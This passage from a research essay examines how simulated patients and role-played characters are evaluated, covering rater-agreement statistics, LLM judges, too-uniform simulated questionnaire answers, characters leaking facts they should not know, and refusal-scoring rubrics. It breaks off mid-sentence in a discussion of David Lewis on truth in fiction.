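The effect is large enough to matter for PatientSim. If two clinicians each gave a 4 to a random 95% of sentences and a 3 to the rest, they would both average 3.95, and their AC1 would be about 0.90. Clinicians A and C had slightly higher averages, 3.955 and 3.985. If they had assigned their 3s at random, their AC1 would have been about 0.94. Their actual AC1 was 0.97, so only a small part of it comes from real agreement.

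This problem also affects the audit in *Think Like a Doctor*. The annotators found contradictions in only 0.75% of the patient's replies, and their agreement (AC1) was 0.98. Annotators who each marked 0.75% of the replies at random would also score 0.98.

If Kyung and colleagues calculated AC1 on the full four-point scale, Clinician D must have given exactly the same score as the other doctors in roughly 87% of cases. If D had given only 3s and 4s, D's average of 3.781 would require a 3 for about 22% of sentences, which is too many for that much agreement with three doctors who nearly always gave a 4. D must therefore have given some 1s or 2s, so at least one doctor found some inventions unlikely or contradictory, which the average of 3.91 doesn't show.

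Kappa can be high even when ratings are lopsided. The two physicians who audited the simulated patient for *GPAgentBench-2K* passed 96.9% of its turns as consistent with the record, and their kappa was 0.98, which is only possible if they failed almost exactly the same turns. The PatientSim paper reports AC1 for its clinicians, but not kappa or the number of sentences that two doctors both marked down. Either figure would help show whether they agreed on which inventions were bad.

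### Was the test too easy?

Scores this close to the maximum can mean that the models are good at inventing plausible details, that the test is easy, or both. Several features of the design made high scores more likely.

The rating scale mainly measures whether a sentence is consistent with the profile and the conversation. A 1 means the sentence clearly contradicts them, and a 4 means it is highly consistent, "with strong clinical and contextual support". A detail on a topic the profile never mentions cannot contradict the profile. For example, a man with a blocked intestine could say he had toast or eggs for breakfast, and either answer would get much the same score.

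A strict reading of the scale would give many such details a 3, because a 3 allows for a lack of specific supporting details, and details missing from the profile often lack that support. Yet Gemini's averages are close to 4, so it must have given the top score to many sentences just because nothing contradicted them. The Tübingen group's scale separated these cases by reserving its top marks for answers relevant to the patient's illness. *The Average Patient* (2026) also objects that plausibility ratings of simulated psychiatric patients don't compare the answers with those of real people.

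The choice of patients also helped. The five conditions are common and well documented, so a language model's training data contains many descriptions of them. PatientSim's researchers also removed profiles that fit their diagnosis poorly, which would have excluded some patients whose symptoms were unusual for their disease. In the Tübingen study, GPT-3.5's implausible answers about diet were for a patient who differed from what the model would predict.

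Every patient in the plausibility test was neutral and clear-headed. PatientSim can also play patients who are distrustful, impatient, overanxious, overly positive, talkative or confused, but Kyung and colleagues didn't rate the plausibility of what these patients invented. In Shawon and colleagues' study, a patient's manner strongly affected how much it invented. Manner also affected diagnosis in a separate test of PatientSim, where the doctor model included the right disease among its five suggestions for 71% of neutral patients but only 38% of overly positive ones, who play down their symptoms.

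### Can a language model do the rating?

Kyung and colleagues paid their four clinicians €2,500 for 45 hours of work, and had them rate plausibility for only one of the eight patient models, Llama 3.3. Gemini alone rated the other seven. The evidence for trusting its scores is that it agreed with each doctor on Llama 3.3's sentences, with an AC1 of 0.88 to 0.96. But Gemini, like the doctors, gave nearly every sentence a 4, so these figures have the same weakness as those for agreement between doctors.

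Another result from the same paper suggests how much of this agreement comes from the lopsided scores. The clinicians also interviewed 108 simulated patients and rated how much each one communicated like a real emergency patient. When Gemini rated the same conversations for realism, its AC1 with the clinicians was only 0.32. AC2, a version of the statistic for ordered scales that gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.88. Gemini's scores were usually close to the clinicians' scores but often not the same. If most inventions deserve a 3 or a 4, a judge needs to be able to tell those two scores apart.

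Raters can agree on the general level of quality but not on which examples are better or worse. *DischargeBench* (2026) tests AI systems that explain discharge instructions to simulated patients. When physicians and an LLM judge scored the quality of these conversations, agreement (AC2) was 0.87 between physicians and 0.82 between the judge and the physicians. However, the correlation between their rankings was only 0.21 between physicians and 0.28 between the judge and the physicians, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. A judge like this could confirm that a simulator is generally good but couldn't identify the conversations that need fixing.

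Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 LLM judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. On MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons in which human experts chose the better of two chatbot answers, Gemini matched the experts 82.5% of the time, but its kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was 0.44. All 21 judges showed a gap of at least 33 percentage points between the two measures. Part of the gap may come from tied comparisons, which the simple agreement rate leaves out.

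Gemini 2.5 Flash was also one of two judges whose verdicts were very consistent but strongly biased by an answer's position in the pair. That bias can't affect PatientSim, where the judge rates one sentence at a time. But it shows that a judge can give the same verdict every time and still be wrong, so repeating PatientSim's ratings wouldn't validate them.

Newer judges are better at some tasks. On JudgeBench, whose items have objectively correct answers, Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.88, compared with 0.58 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. On MT-Bench, which depends on preference, its kappa was 0.49, only slightly higher than Gemini's. Spotting a contradiction in a patient's history is probably more like JudgeBench, and deciding whether a harmless detail deserves a 3 or a 4 is more like MT-Bench. A newer judge might therefore improve ratings at the low end of PatientSim's scale more than at the top.

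*PatientHub* (2026), a software framework for building and testing simulated patients, treats its LLM ratings of realism as illustrative only. It cites earlier studies in which LLM judges' scores for simulated patients agreed weakly with experts' scores or were even negatively correlated with them. It also warns that such scores can depend on the rubric's wording and the reply's length.

### Avoiding the rating, or testing the raters

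Some evaluations count every unsupported detail as an error, whether or not it is plausible. *MentalHospital* (2026), a simulated psychiatric hospital, counts any symptom, experience or cause that the patient's record doesn't support as a hallucination. It also tests whether the simulated patient accepts false premises, for example by asking about the side effects of a drug the patient has never taken. The physicians' audit for *GPAgentBench-2K* also counted unsupported details as errors, and rated realism separately. *DIPSY* (2026), which tests psychiatric interviews, scores realism and fidelity to the profile on separate graded scales.

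Researchers who want to rate the plausibility of invented details could first check whether their raters notice an implausible one. Shawon and colleagues did something similar for accuracy. Their simulated patients made so few mistakes that an annotator could have agreed with everyone else by labeling every medical concept "accurate". They therefore replaced 292 of the 1,786 concepts with similar but wrong ones, such as "prehypertension" for "hypertension".

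The planted errors were hard to catch. Kappa between the two human annotators was 0.73 for all concepts but only 0.30 for the planted errors. Between the humans and the LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 0.78 to 0.24. These low values are partly due to the same statistical problem as before, since nearly all the planted errors should get the same label.

The judge was also weaker at finding details absent from the profile. Shawon and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect match. The score was 0.75 between the two people and 0.58 between the judge and the people's final labels.

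The same method would work for plausibility. A researcher could have a stroke patient mention running a marathon the day before, or have a heart attack patient report a cough and chills that point to pneumonia, and then count how many of these details the doctors and the LLM judge rate as implausible. If they caught most of them, an average rating of 3.9 for the simulated patient's own inventions would be much stronger evidence that those inventions are plausible.

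## What can a plausibility rating miss?

Suppose 10% of people with some condition have fainting spells, and a simulated patient's profile names the condition but doesn't mention fainting. A doctor asks about it and the patient says no. A clinician should rate this answer as highly plausible, since nine in ten real patients with the condition would say the same. But if 1,000 simulated patients with the condition all say no, about 100 of them should have said yes, even though each answer is plausible on its own.

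Nobody could notice this from one transcript. Ten denials in a row would prove little, because a simulator with the correct rate would produce them 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). A reviewer would have to count 29 in a row before that chance fell below 5%. The clinicians who rated PatientSim's inventions for Kyung and colleagues read 39 interviews each, but these covered five conditions, so each clinician saw about eight patients per condition.

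### Plausible patients with the wrong totals

Keough (2026), in *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, found this kind of failure in simulated answers to the PHQ-8, a questionnaire that scores each of eight depression symptoms from 0 to 3. Each prompt described a person by race, gender identity, income and relationship status. Four inexpensive models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, each answered for 120 such people, 30 times under each of two wordings, producing 28,800 completed questionnaires.

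Taken individually, the simulated patients gave answers that made sense. A diagnosis of depression requires low mood or a loss of interest, and 97.3% of the simulated patients with a high total score reported at least one of the two on more than half the days. If the models had chosen each answer independently, about 90% would have.

As a group, the simulated patients did not resemble any real population. Among those whom Keough could compare with national survey data, 18.2% scored high enough to suggest treatment, compared with 7.5% of American adults. About one adult in 170 scores in the severe range, so about 85 of the 14,400 questionnaires should have had severe scores, but none did. Black adults in the survey scored 0.33 points higher on average than White adults. The simulated patients showed no such gap, so a researcher using them to look for a racial disparity would have wrongly concluded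 that there was none.

Part of this may come from the prompts, which called for the statistically likely answers for one described person and never for a varied group. Keough therefore makes no claim about whether the models reproduce the spread of real scores. Interviewers also conducted the survey for most of the period, and people may admit to fewer symptoms when speaking to someone. The check on individual cases was a single arithmetic rule, which is easier to pass than a clinician's review.

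### Comparing patients who have the same total

A simulated patient can have the correct total score on a questionnaire but the wrong symptoms. *The Average Patient*, published in November 2026, accounts for this by comparing simulated patients only with real respondents who have the same total score. Its main questionnaire is the PHQ-9, which adds an item about thoughts of death or self-harm to the PHQ-8. The real answers came from 41,714 adults in a US health survey.

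The researchers tested 17 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A typical prompt told the model only that it was a person with mild, moderate, moderately severe or severe depression. Some prompts also warned that questionnaires can detect exaggeration. Since the profile gave a severity but no symptoms, the model had to improvise nearly every answer.

The study measures variation by taking two people with the same total and adding up how far apart their answers are on each item. In the invented example below, all four people have a total of 16.

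| Symptom | Real person A | Real person B | Simulated patient A | Simulated patient B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little interest | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Low mood | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Poor sleep | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Fatigue | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Appetite | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Worthlessness | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Concentration | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Slowness or restlessness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Thoughts of death | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

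The two real people differ by 10 points in all and the two simulated patients by 2, so the real pair is five times as varied. In the study, real respondents with totals from 15 to 24 were between 3.0 and 8.6 times as varied as the simulated patients, depending on the model. Across nine comparisons, which used questionnaires on depression, anxiety, eating disorders and other conditions, the ratio ranged from 1.5 to 11.

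Simulated patients also had too many symptoms, each at a middling level. For every model, at least 99% of questionnaires with totals from 15 to 24 reported all of the first eight symptoms, compared with only 47% to 62% of those from real people with the same totals. The US survey covers the general public, but depressed patients in a Chinese treatment trial were even less likely to report every symptom than survey respondents with the same totals, so the difference isn't caused by comparing simulated patients with healthy people.

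Simulated patients instead underreported symptoms that are unusual for their condition. On a questionnaire about physical complaints, 76% of real respondents reported fainting spells, compared with 21% of simulated patients with the same total scores. This is a milder form of the problem in the opening example, where a symptom vanished.

### What people faking an illness add

To test whether anyone who pretends to be ill gives such uniform answers, the researchers used data from a study in which university students completed a questionnaire on 20 symptoms of post-traumatic stress. Sixty-nine had suffered a psychological or physical injury. Of the uninjured students, 46 answered honestly and 39 were told to fake an injury to obtain a tuition discount, with no risk of discovery. The 17 models then played the same three roles.

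The fakers answered "not at all" 0.90 times as often as injured students with the same totals, a difference that could be due to chance. Every model playing an injured student gave that answer less than 0.4 times as often. A statistical classifier could tell 16 of the 17 models from the injured students but could not tell the fakers from them, though it had data on so few injured students that it might have missed subtle differences.

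Pretending doesn't explain the pattern by itself, because people inventing an illness also leave some symptoms out, much as real patients do. Their totals were no higher than those of the injured students, whereas 15 of the 17 models raised their totals when told to cheat. This evidence comes from only one study with 39 fakers, and it concerns how many symptoms each person claimed more than how much the fakers differed from one another.

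### Why the answers are so alike

*The Average Patient* proposes that a model answers each question at the level typical of the named condition and severity. For a moderately depressed patient, that means 2 out of 3 on every item and a total of 18, although the questionnaire's moderate range is 10 to 14. The models' median total was 17. The hypothesis fits mild depression less well, predicting 9 when the median was 12.

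The study also puts a limit on how varied simulated patients can be:

H(X) ≤ I(Π; X) + Σₖ H(Xₖ | Π)

H is entropy in bits, X is a completed questionnaire, Xₖ is the answer to item k, and Π is the profile. Simulated patients can differ for only two reasons: their profiles lead to different answers (the first term on the right), or the model sometimes answers the same question differently for the same profile (the second term). If the profiles differ only in which of four severity levels they name, they contribute at most 2 bits.

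The second term was also small. For a given severity, the models' answers averaged 0.29 to 0.73 bits per item. Over nine items, that allows at most as much variety as an even choice among 6 to 97 different ways of filling in the questionnaire. For real people with the same totals, the limit is roughly 1,300 to 12,500.

More randomness would not solve the problem, because symptoms occur in combinations. Among real people with the same total, those who sleep badly are somewhat more likely to be tired, and this link was largely missing in the simulated patients. When the researchers added random changes until the simulated patients were as varied as real ones, the combinations of symptoms became even less realistic.

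Better prompts helped only partly. Across seven models, the median variation was 16% of the real level with the basic prompt, 29% when the prompt pointed out that people with the same severity differ, and 48% when it included five real people's answers. Detailed profiles from two published simulators reached about 40%. Larger models didn't reliably produce more variation, and the pattern persisted when models reasoned before answering.

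The same pattern appeared in conversation when the researchers ran interviews with fixed questions and had another language model complete the PHQ-9 from each transcript. Simulated patients given only a severity level had all eight symptoms in at least 97.5% of interviews. When the profile listed a real person's symptoms and the model only had to put them into words, the interviews recovered half to two thirds of the variation among the people who supplied the profiles.

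### Earlier findings from survey research

Social scientists had already encountered this problem with simulated survey respondents. *The Average Patient* reviews their work. Argyle and colleagues (2023) reported an encouraging result, that models given suitable profiles can reproduce some opinions of groups. But Santurkar and colleagues (2023) found that the spread of the models' opinions did not match that of the groups they represented. Bisbee and colleagues (2024) found that simulated answers varied less than those of real respondents and changed with the wording of the prompt. Petrov and colleagues (2024) found that models matched averages better than individuals.

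The clinical study also compares respondents with equal total scores. Without this comparison, simulated respondents might look too similar merely because they were all about equally ill.

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more hopeful about simulating research subjects. They acknowledge that results so far are limited but argue that the remaining obstacles are tractable. The blog post *Validating language models as study participants* describes one way around them, which is to survey some real people as well and use their answers to correct the model's. If the method is properly tuned, the combined estimate should be at least as precise as one from the people alone. However, a model that always denies fainting cannot improve the estimate, because its answer is the same for everyone.

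### Comparing replies with real and acted conversations

Researchers can also ask a simulated patient the questions that a doctor asked a real one, then compare the replies. *Multi-Stage Patient Role-Playing Framework for Realistic Clinical Interactions* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with consultations about digestive problems. Each model received the patient's medical information, a description of the patient's personality and communication, and the doctor's question. The real patient's reply served as the reference.

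One of their measures, BLEU-1, is roughly the share of words in the model's reply that also occur in the reference. Seven models scored between 0.13 and 0.20, so they rarely used the patient's words. But word overlap depends on style as well as content. If the patient said "No, I'm not allergic to penicillin," the contradictory reply "Yes, I'm allergic to penicillin" shares four of its five words with the reference, while "Never had a problem with it," which agrees with the patient, shares none.

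An LLM judge also scored the replies from 1 to 5 for factual consistency, which concerns content, and naturalness, which concerns style. DeepSeek-V3 had the lowest word overlap of the seven models but the highest naturalness score, so a model can sound natural to a judge without sounding like the patient it is playing.

Jiang and colleagues then had a model write each reply in three stages. It first settled the medical facts, then added personality and emotion, and finally adjusted the wording to match how well the patient remembers, understands and speaks. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, this raised BLEU-1 from 0.183 to 0.203, factual consistency from 3.80 to 3.92 and naturalness from 3.82 to 3.94.

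Many of the reference replies probably didn't come from real patients. The researchers collected data from 150 people, then had Qwen2.5-72B write more cases to balance the mix of personalities, bringing the final set to 591. Experts reviewed the added cases, but Qwen2.5-72B still had the highest word overlap with the reference replies among the seven models, perhaps partly because it was being compared with its own writing.

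Because real consultations are hard to obtain, *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?* (Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and colleagues, 2025) used acted ones, in which medical students played the doctors and resident doctors played patients with breathing problems. The researchers turned 44 transcripts into profiles and had GPT-4o answer the students' questions. They gave it the same instruction to make up missing details as in their later comparison of ten models.

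Two reviewers checked 1,094 exchanges and found false or fabricated information in 2.8% and missing information in 0.3%. They judged each conversation against its own profile, so the check can't show whether the simulated patients as a group answer no too often. In one printed conversation, the patient answers no to eleven questions in a row, on topics from ear pain to night sweats. Each denial is believable for someone with a long-standing cough, whether the profile specified it or the model invented it.

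The same study included a Turing test, in which psychology students read ten conversation excerpts with human patients and ten with simulated ones, and tried to tell them apart. Half of the students received a hint that computers tend to write more formally, avoid "um" and sometimes give longer answers.

| | Human patients judged human | Simulated patients judged human |
|---|---|---|
| Without the hint | 78% | 68% |
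| With the hint | 85% | 48% |

Without the hint, students identified only 32% of the simulated patients, and the researchers count this below-chance result as passing the Turing test. But the students called nearly three quarters of all excerpts human, so they would have missed most simulated patients even by guessing at that rate. The hint, which concerned only style, made them much better at telling real and simulated patients apart. The test therefore shows only that GPT-4o's style was hard to recognize for readers who didn't know what to look for, and the simulated patients' symptoms may still have been unrealistic.

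Matos, Buege and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *The complexities of patient-centred conversational artificial intelligence*, which compares simulated patients with real ones. They built a simulator after analyzing 2,053 conversations between patients and a chatbot. Fifteen people then tried to tell real conversations from simulated ones and were right 55% of the time.

The study of GPT-4o also used a program that scores how similar two texts are in meaning, with 1 as a perfect match. The simulated and human replies averaged 0.87. In the same group's November 2026 comparison of ten models, Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and colleagues used the program to compare doctors' questions with the human patients' answers, and the average was 0.84. A question and its answer share a topic without making the same claim, so much of the 0.87 may also reflect a shared topic.

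In that comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came closest to the human replies in meaning. All ten models stayed closer to the wording or topic of the question than the human patients did, which is a difference in style, like the models' longer replies and fewer hesitations. The researchers caution that resembling an acted patient is not evidence of clinical correctness.

### What each standard can detect

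The fainting example shows how much the choice of standard matters. Suppose researchers simulate 1,000 real patients, 100 of whom have fainting spells that their profiles don't mention. One simulator always denies fainting, while another reports it for a random 10% of patients.

| Standard | Always denies fainting | Reports it for a random 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Expert rates one answer | Passes | Passes unless fainting clashes with the case |
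| Answer matches the same real patient's | 90% correct | 82% correct |
| Share of patients who faint matches the real share | Fails (0% instead of 10%) | Passes |

In the middle row, the random simulator agrees with a real patient 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 for both saying no, plus 0.1 × 0.1 for both saying yes). The simulator that always says no agrees 90% of the time, so scoring by individual answers favors it even though it eliminated the symptom. To beat both, a simulator would have to infer from the rest of the profile which patients are likely to faint.

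Checking only that the overall share of patients who faint matches the population would miss fainting in patients whose other symptoms make it unlikely. An expert reading the case could catch that. In *GPAgentBench-2K*, physicians asked of each reply, "Could this turn plausibly have been said by a real patient", which is a good way to find a statement that doesn't belong but can't reveal one that is missing from every transcript.

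Experts also disagree when the differences are subtle. For *Think Like a Doctor*, three physicians compared two simulators' replies at the same point in 41 conversations. They preferred the vaguer simulator in 46.3% of cases and the other in 24.4%, and rated the rest comparable. Their agreement (AC1) was 0.06, barely above chance, but rose to 0.48 where they made a definite choice within their own area of expertise.

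### Does a teaching case have to be typical?

Teachers can fairly object that they don't choose cases to be statistically representative. A patient having a heart attack without chest pain is a useful case because most patients do have pain. A student usually interviews one such patient once, and needs answers that are consistent and medically sound. If the lesson depends on a symptom such as fainting, the teacher can write it into the profile.

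The objection is weaker for a large collection of cases. A student who practiced only on depressed patients with every symptom might never learn to recognize severe depression in someone who sleeps well. *Demographic biases in AI generated simulated patient cohorts*, which examines age, sex and ethnicity in simulated British patients, argues that the educational value of such cohorts depends on how closely they mirror the real population. Teachers can deliberately make a cohort differ from that population, but they may not notice when a model's improvised details do so.

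Simulated patients have less freedom to improvise when they are used to test doctor models. *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026), which covers psychiatric assessment, calls the patient simulator "part of the measurement instrument" because its replies determine what evidence an interviewer can obtain. *The Average Patient* compared an AI interviewer that rated each symptom with a hypothetical one that always reported every symptom. When the patients had real people's symptom profiles, the AI interviewer was right about 96% to 98% of symptoms and the hypothetical one about 81%. When the patients' profiles gave only severity, they had almost every symptom, so the test couldn't distinguish a careful interviewer from one that ignored the answers.

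A test doesn't need the same mix of diseases as a real clinic. Its designers can include many rare diseases and give them less weight in the final score, because they know how many they included. They can't make the same correction for symptoms that the model adds or removes when it fills gaps, unless they know how often real patients have those symptoms. A doctor relies on those frequencies to interpret each answer, as in the earlier example with Bayes' rule.

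Variety in how patients talk can also matter. Matos and colleagues had four language models judge how urgently patients needed care, using five kinds of simulated patient and 1,164 cases graded by clinicians. The patient's communication style significantly changed the results, so a doctor model that does well with calm, articulate patients may do worse with its real users.

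## What changes when the character comes from a novel, from history or from life?

Simulated patients are mostly invented or anonymous, so a detail that a model makes up about them can be implausible but can rarely be proved false. For characters from novels, history and public life, relevant facts exist outside the prompt. The model's training data often includes those facts, along with much that the character could never have known. Most research on playing such characters therefore aims to make the model refuse more often.

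### Characters that know too much

In a standard example from *Character-LLM*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2023) asked a simulated Beethoven how to write a quick sort, a common sorting routine, in the programming language Python. Alpaca, a small open model working from a description of the composer, answered as a programmer would. ChatGPT's Beethoven said he was not familiar with Python, but then compared composing to arranging "the elements in a sorting algorithm". Shao and colleagues call it character hallucination when a model uses knowledge its character would not have, even if that knowledge is correct.

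To address this, the researchers trained a separate copy of a small model, LLaMA 7B, for each of nine characters, including Cleopatra, Isaac Newton, Martin Luther King and Lord Voldemort. GPT-3.5 read passages from each character's Wikipedia page, listed scenes that probably took place, and wrote about 1,600 of them per character as scripts with dialogue and private thoughts. The researchers then added fewer than 100 "protective scenes" per character, in which somebody keeps asking about things the character cannot know and the character is bewildered. After this training, Beethoven replied to the Python question, "I'm sorry, I don't understand what you mean". A version trained without the protective scenes tried to answer it.

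Protective scenes cover only knowledge that clashes with the character's identity or era. When the researchers asked the same Beethoven about his parents, he said that his mother had helped him in his early years in Vienna, "where she worked as a seamstress to make ends meet". Beethoven's mother died in Bonn in 1787, five years before he settled in Vienna. The detail may have come from one of GPT-3.5's scenes, or the trained model may have made it up. Shao and colleagues praise the reply's memories of a harsh father as closer to how a person would talk, but don't comment on the claim that his mother was a seamstress in Vienna.

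### Confusion and flat denial

A character can also reject a question in the wrong way. Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing and Mitigating the Challenge of Detecting Character Knowledge Errors*, took 495 true statements about the same nine characters and had GPT-4o alter each one in two ways, which gave 990 questions. One alteration inserts a mistake that the character should correct. For example, a question to Beethoven names his friend Karl Amenda as his violin and viola teacher, while the original statement names a relative, Franz Rovantini. The other inserts something the character could never have heard of. One question to King is whether he was the son of Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python.

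Llama 3 8B, playing Martin Luther King Jr., corrected a questioner by saying that he was not the son of Guido van Rossum, the creator of the Python programming language, and that his father was Martin Luther King Sr. The reply is accurate, but Zhang and colleagues treat it as a failure because King died in 1968 and should have been puzzled by the name and the language. When they put four worked examples in the prompt, the same model replied that it was "not familiar with this Guido van Rossum you speak of". They argue that the character should respond to such questions with confusion, and that models that reject the questions outright have failed to detect what is wrong with them.

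In a medical interview, a default "no" can mislead the doctor about a symptom. Here the "no" is right about King's father but misleading about what King had heard of. The example is a little unfair as a test, though, because King knew who his father was and could have denied the claim without knowing anything about van Rossum. The model's King shows knowledge he shouldn't have when he repeats the description of van Rossum without asking what Python is. The scoring is also less strict than the argument, since it accepts either doubt or refusal, and another language model decided which replies qualified.

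None of the 21 models tested got more than 65% right on either kind of question. GPT-4o corrected 44% of the mistakes and met 52% of the impossible references with doubt or refusal. These models are old now, but the experiments on GPT-3.5 are still informative because they separate two skills. Worked examples raised its score on impossible references from 25% to 61% but barely changed its score on mistakes. Passages retrieved from Wikipedia raised its score on mistakes from 24% to 47% but barely changed its score on impossible references. A model can apparently learn to sound baffled from examples, but it needs the facts to correct an error. In the best method, the model recalled related facts, looked them up and wrote out its doubts about the question before replying. This brought GPT-3.5 to 74% on mistakes and 86% on impossible references.

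### A boundary that moves with the plot

An era is a crude boundary for what a character in a novel knows, because two people in the same house know different things and both know more by the last chapter. *Staying in Character* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces KBF-QA, a test built from eight novels, including *Dracula*, *Treasure Island* and *Solaris*. It has 4,386 multiple-choice questions, each addressed to one character at one point in the story. Each question offers four possible answers and a refusal, "I cannot answer this from my own knowledge". The character could know the answer to 2,442 questions and should refuse the other 1,944.

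Two of the questions are for Dr. Seward, who runs the asylum in *Dracula*. One asks where his patient went after slipping away one night. Seward and his attendants found the man in the grounds of a deserted house, so he should say so. The other asks whom his friend Lucy imitated in private before her illness worsened. The answer is Mina, but it appears only in Lucy's diary, and nothing indicates that Seward has read the diary at that point, so he should refuse. BookWorld, an earlier system for playing characters from books, answered with Mr. Swales, giving the wrong name to a question it should have refused.

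Tang and colleagues combine the two kinds of accuracy in a weighted harmonic mean:

KBF = (n₁ + n₂) ÷ (n₁ ÷ answer accuracy + n₂ ÷ refusal accuracy)

Here n₁ is the number of questions the character should answer and n₂ the number it should refuse. The score is zero if either accuracy is zero, so a character that refuses everything scores zero. All systems in the table used GPT-5-mini.

| System | Correct answers | Correct refusals | Combined score |
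|---|---|---|---|
| Character description only | 36.4% | 38.2% | 37.2% |
| Basic search of the novel | 63.8% | 10.0% | 18.9% |
| BookWorld | 41.6% | 35.5% | 38.7% |
| ReverieMem | 68.1% | 81.2% | 73.3% |
| ReverieMem without limits on who knows what | 55.0% | 49.8% | 52.6% |

Searching the novel helped the model answer questions but left it almost unable to refuse them. The search finds the passage that best matches the question, so when a question goes beyond the character's knowledge, the passage reveals what the character doesn't know.

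ReverieMem, the researchers' own system, labels each fact with the characters who could know it. A character could know a fact by taking part in the event, witnessing it, or belonging to a group where the fact was public, or because it was common knowledge. The system then searches only the facts available to the character who is speaking. Its lead over the other systems comes partly from the test's design, because the same labeling scheme determines which facts ReverieMem may retrieve and which questions a system should refuse. The researchers also checked the labels without independent annotators.

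### When the model can see what the character cannot

Multiple-choice tests don't show what a character reveals by mistake in free conversation. In many games, the software records who is present, who can hear whom and which languages each character speaks, and gives this record to the model that writes the character's lines. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether the model reveals this information in those lines. The title borrows psychologists' term for the difficulty of setting aside what one knows when thinking about someone who knows less.

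In one scene, a character who speaks no Spanish overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is in the warehouse. A companion then asks what they said. Each of the 480 scenes has a twin that differs only in the object and the place, so the test can separate leaks from lucky guesses:

Net use = share of replies naming the scene's own fact − share naming the twin's fact

A character who merely guesses should mention both equally often and score about zero.

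Across 11 fairly small open-weight models, net use of speech the character couldn't understand was 66.7 percentage points, and net use of speech it couldn't hear was 72.2. When Zhang asked the models outside the role whether the character could understand the foreign speech, ten of them were right in at least 87% of scenes. In the scenes the models judged correctly, net use was still 68.4 points. One character denied understanding the speech but revealed its topic in the same reply: "I can't understand a word they're saying. Something about the parking lot, though." Changing the fact that characters couldn't know also shifted their choices between two places to search by 49 to 63 points.

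Zhang suggests that the models are writing like novelists, who often translate foreign speech for the reader and report what a character failed to notice. Consistent with this, models asked to write the character's line as the scene's author leaked nearly as much as models asked to be the character.

The strongest models did much better. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 stayed at or below one point in the main tests, and Claude Opus 5.5 stayed below six. They still used information the character was allowed to have in about 99% of replies, so they weren't refusing everything. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 26 points when the scene gave only a list of the character's languages, but this fell to three when it reasoned for longer.

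However, good behavior could depend on layout. Gemma 4 31B went from zero to 62 points when Zhang rearranged the scene data and changed nothing else. Changing several features of the prompt at once raised Gemini 3.1 Pro from zero to 21. Each scene was short and had only one hidden fact, so the results don't show how these models would handle a long story.

Keeping the secret out of the prompt was the most reliable remedy. Zhang replaced each inaccessible event with the part the character could observe, such as Alex appearing to put something away. Average net use across the open-weight models fell from 60.7 points to zero, and the characters still reported what they were allowed to know. Deleting the event also stopped the leaks, but the character often failed to mention that anything had happened. The fitting reply in these scenes is a partial answer, such as that the mechanics were speaking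 Spanish and the character didn't understand them.

Kyung and colleagues' simulated emergency patients also depend on an instruction to keep their diagnosis secret. Nobody has run Zhang's test on them, but Zhang's results suggest that a model could follow such an instruction in one prompt and break it in another.

### A scoring rule that punishes invention

Some developers train models on the same principles. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MOA*, use reinforcement learning to improve role-play, with GPT-4o scoring each reply. One of its three rubrics covers what the character knows:

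| Score | Reply |
|---|---|
| 0 | Answers a question beyond the character's knowledge, or refuses one within it |
| 1 | Contradicts the profile or adds several new attributes |
| 2 | Confidently answers about an attribute the profile doesn't mention |
| 3 | Generally fits, with slight inaccuracies or needless elaboration |
| 4 | Mostly consistent, with a minor deviation |
| 5 | Fits completely and adds no new, unrelated attributes |

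The judge uses a reference reply to decide whether the character should answer. A reply scores 0 if it refuses a question that the reference answers, or answers one that the reference refuses.

This works when the profile answers the question, but it makes little allowance for details the profile omits. One profile in the paper reads, in full, "A 19-year-old farmer from New York who is a fitness freak". Suppose a user asks the farmer for his best friend's name. If the reference reply contains a name, a refusal scores 0, and a different, made-up name risks a 2 because the profile doesn't mention a friend. A lenient judge could give a higher score on the grounds that the detail isn't "unrelated", but the prompt also includes an instruction to be extremely strict.

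Training on this rubric taught models when to refuse. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on it alone scored 0.71 on a separate test of telling answerable questions from those the character should refuse, up from 0.49 before reinforcement learning. The training didn't stop models from inventing details. In a sample reply from a model trained on all three rubrics, the farmer recommends exercises for a camping trip and warns against ending up "like me, with a bunch of cramps and sore muscles", though his profile doesn't mention cramps. The detail makes the advice sound like his own, which is presumably what a user wants from a simulated farmer.

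### What the novel leaves out

Every question in KBF-QA is based on a fact from the novel. The test therefore covers facts the character could not know, but not details the character would know that the author never wrote down.

*A Study in Scarlet*, another of the eight novels, introduces Dr. Watson in 1887 without naming a friend from his schooldays, though Watson would obviously know the name. ReverieMem's prompt instructs the character not to add details missing from its memories and facts, and to acknowledge the gap in its own voice. Its Watson should therefore say that he can't supply the name, which would make him seem to have forgotten something that Arthur Conan Doyle never wrote. Zhan and colleagues' patient who wasn't sure whether he smoked had the same problem.

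Doyle's *A Study in Scarlet* doesn't name any of Watson's schoolfriends, but in *The Naval Treaty*, published six years later, Watson recalls one called Percy Phelps. If a model given only the novel improvised the name "Tom", its answer would be sensible, but the later story wouldn't support it. Whether a detail is missing depends on how much of the author's work counts as the profile.

Philosophers have rules for such silences. David Lewis, in *Truth in Fiction* (1978), starts from possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have been. Consider all the worlds in which someone tells the Holmes stories as known fact. Lewis's first rule, slightly simplified, is:

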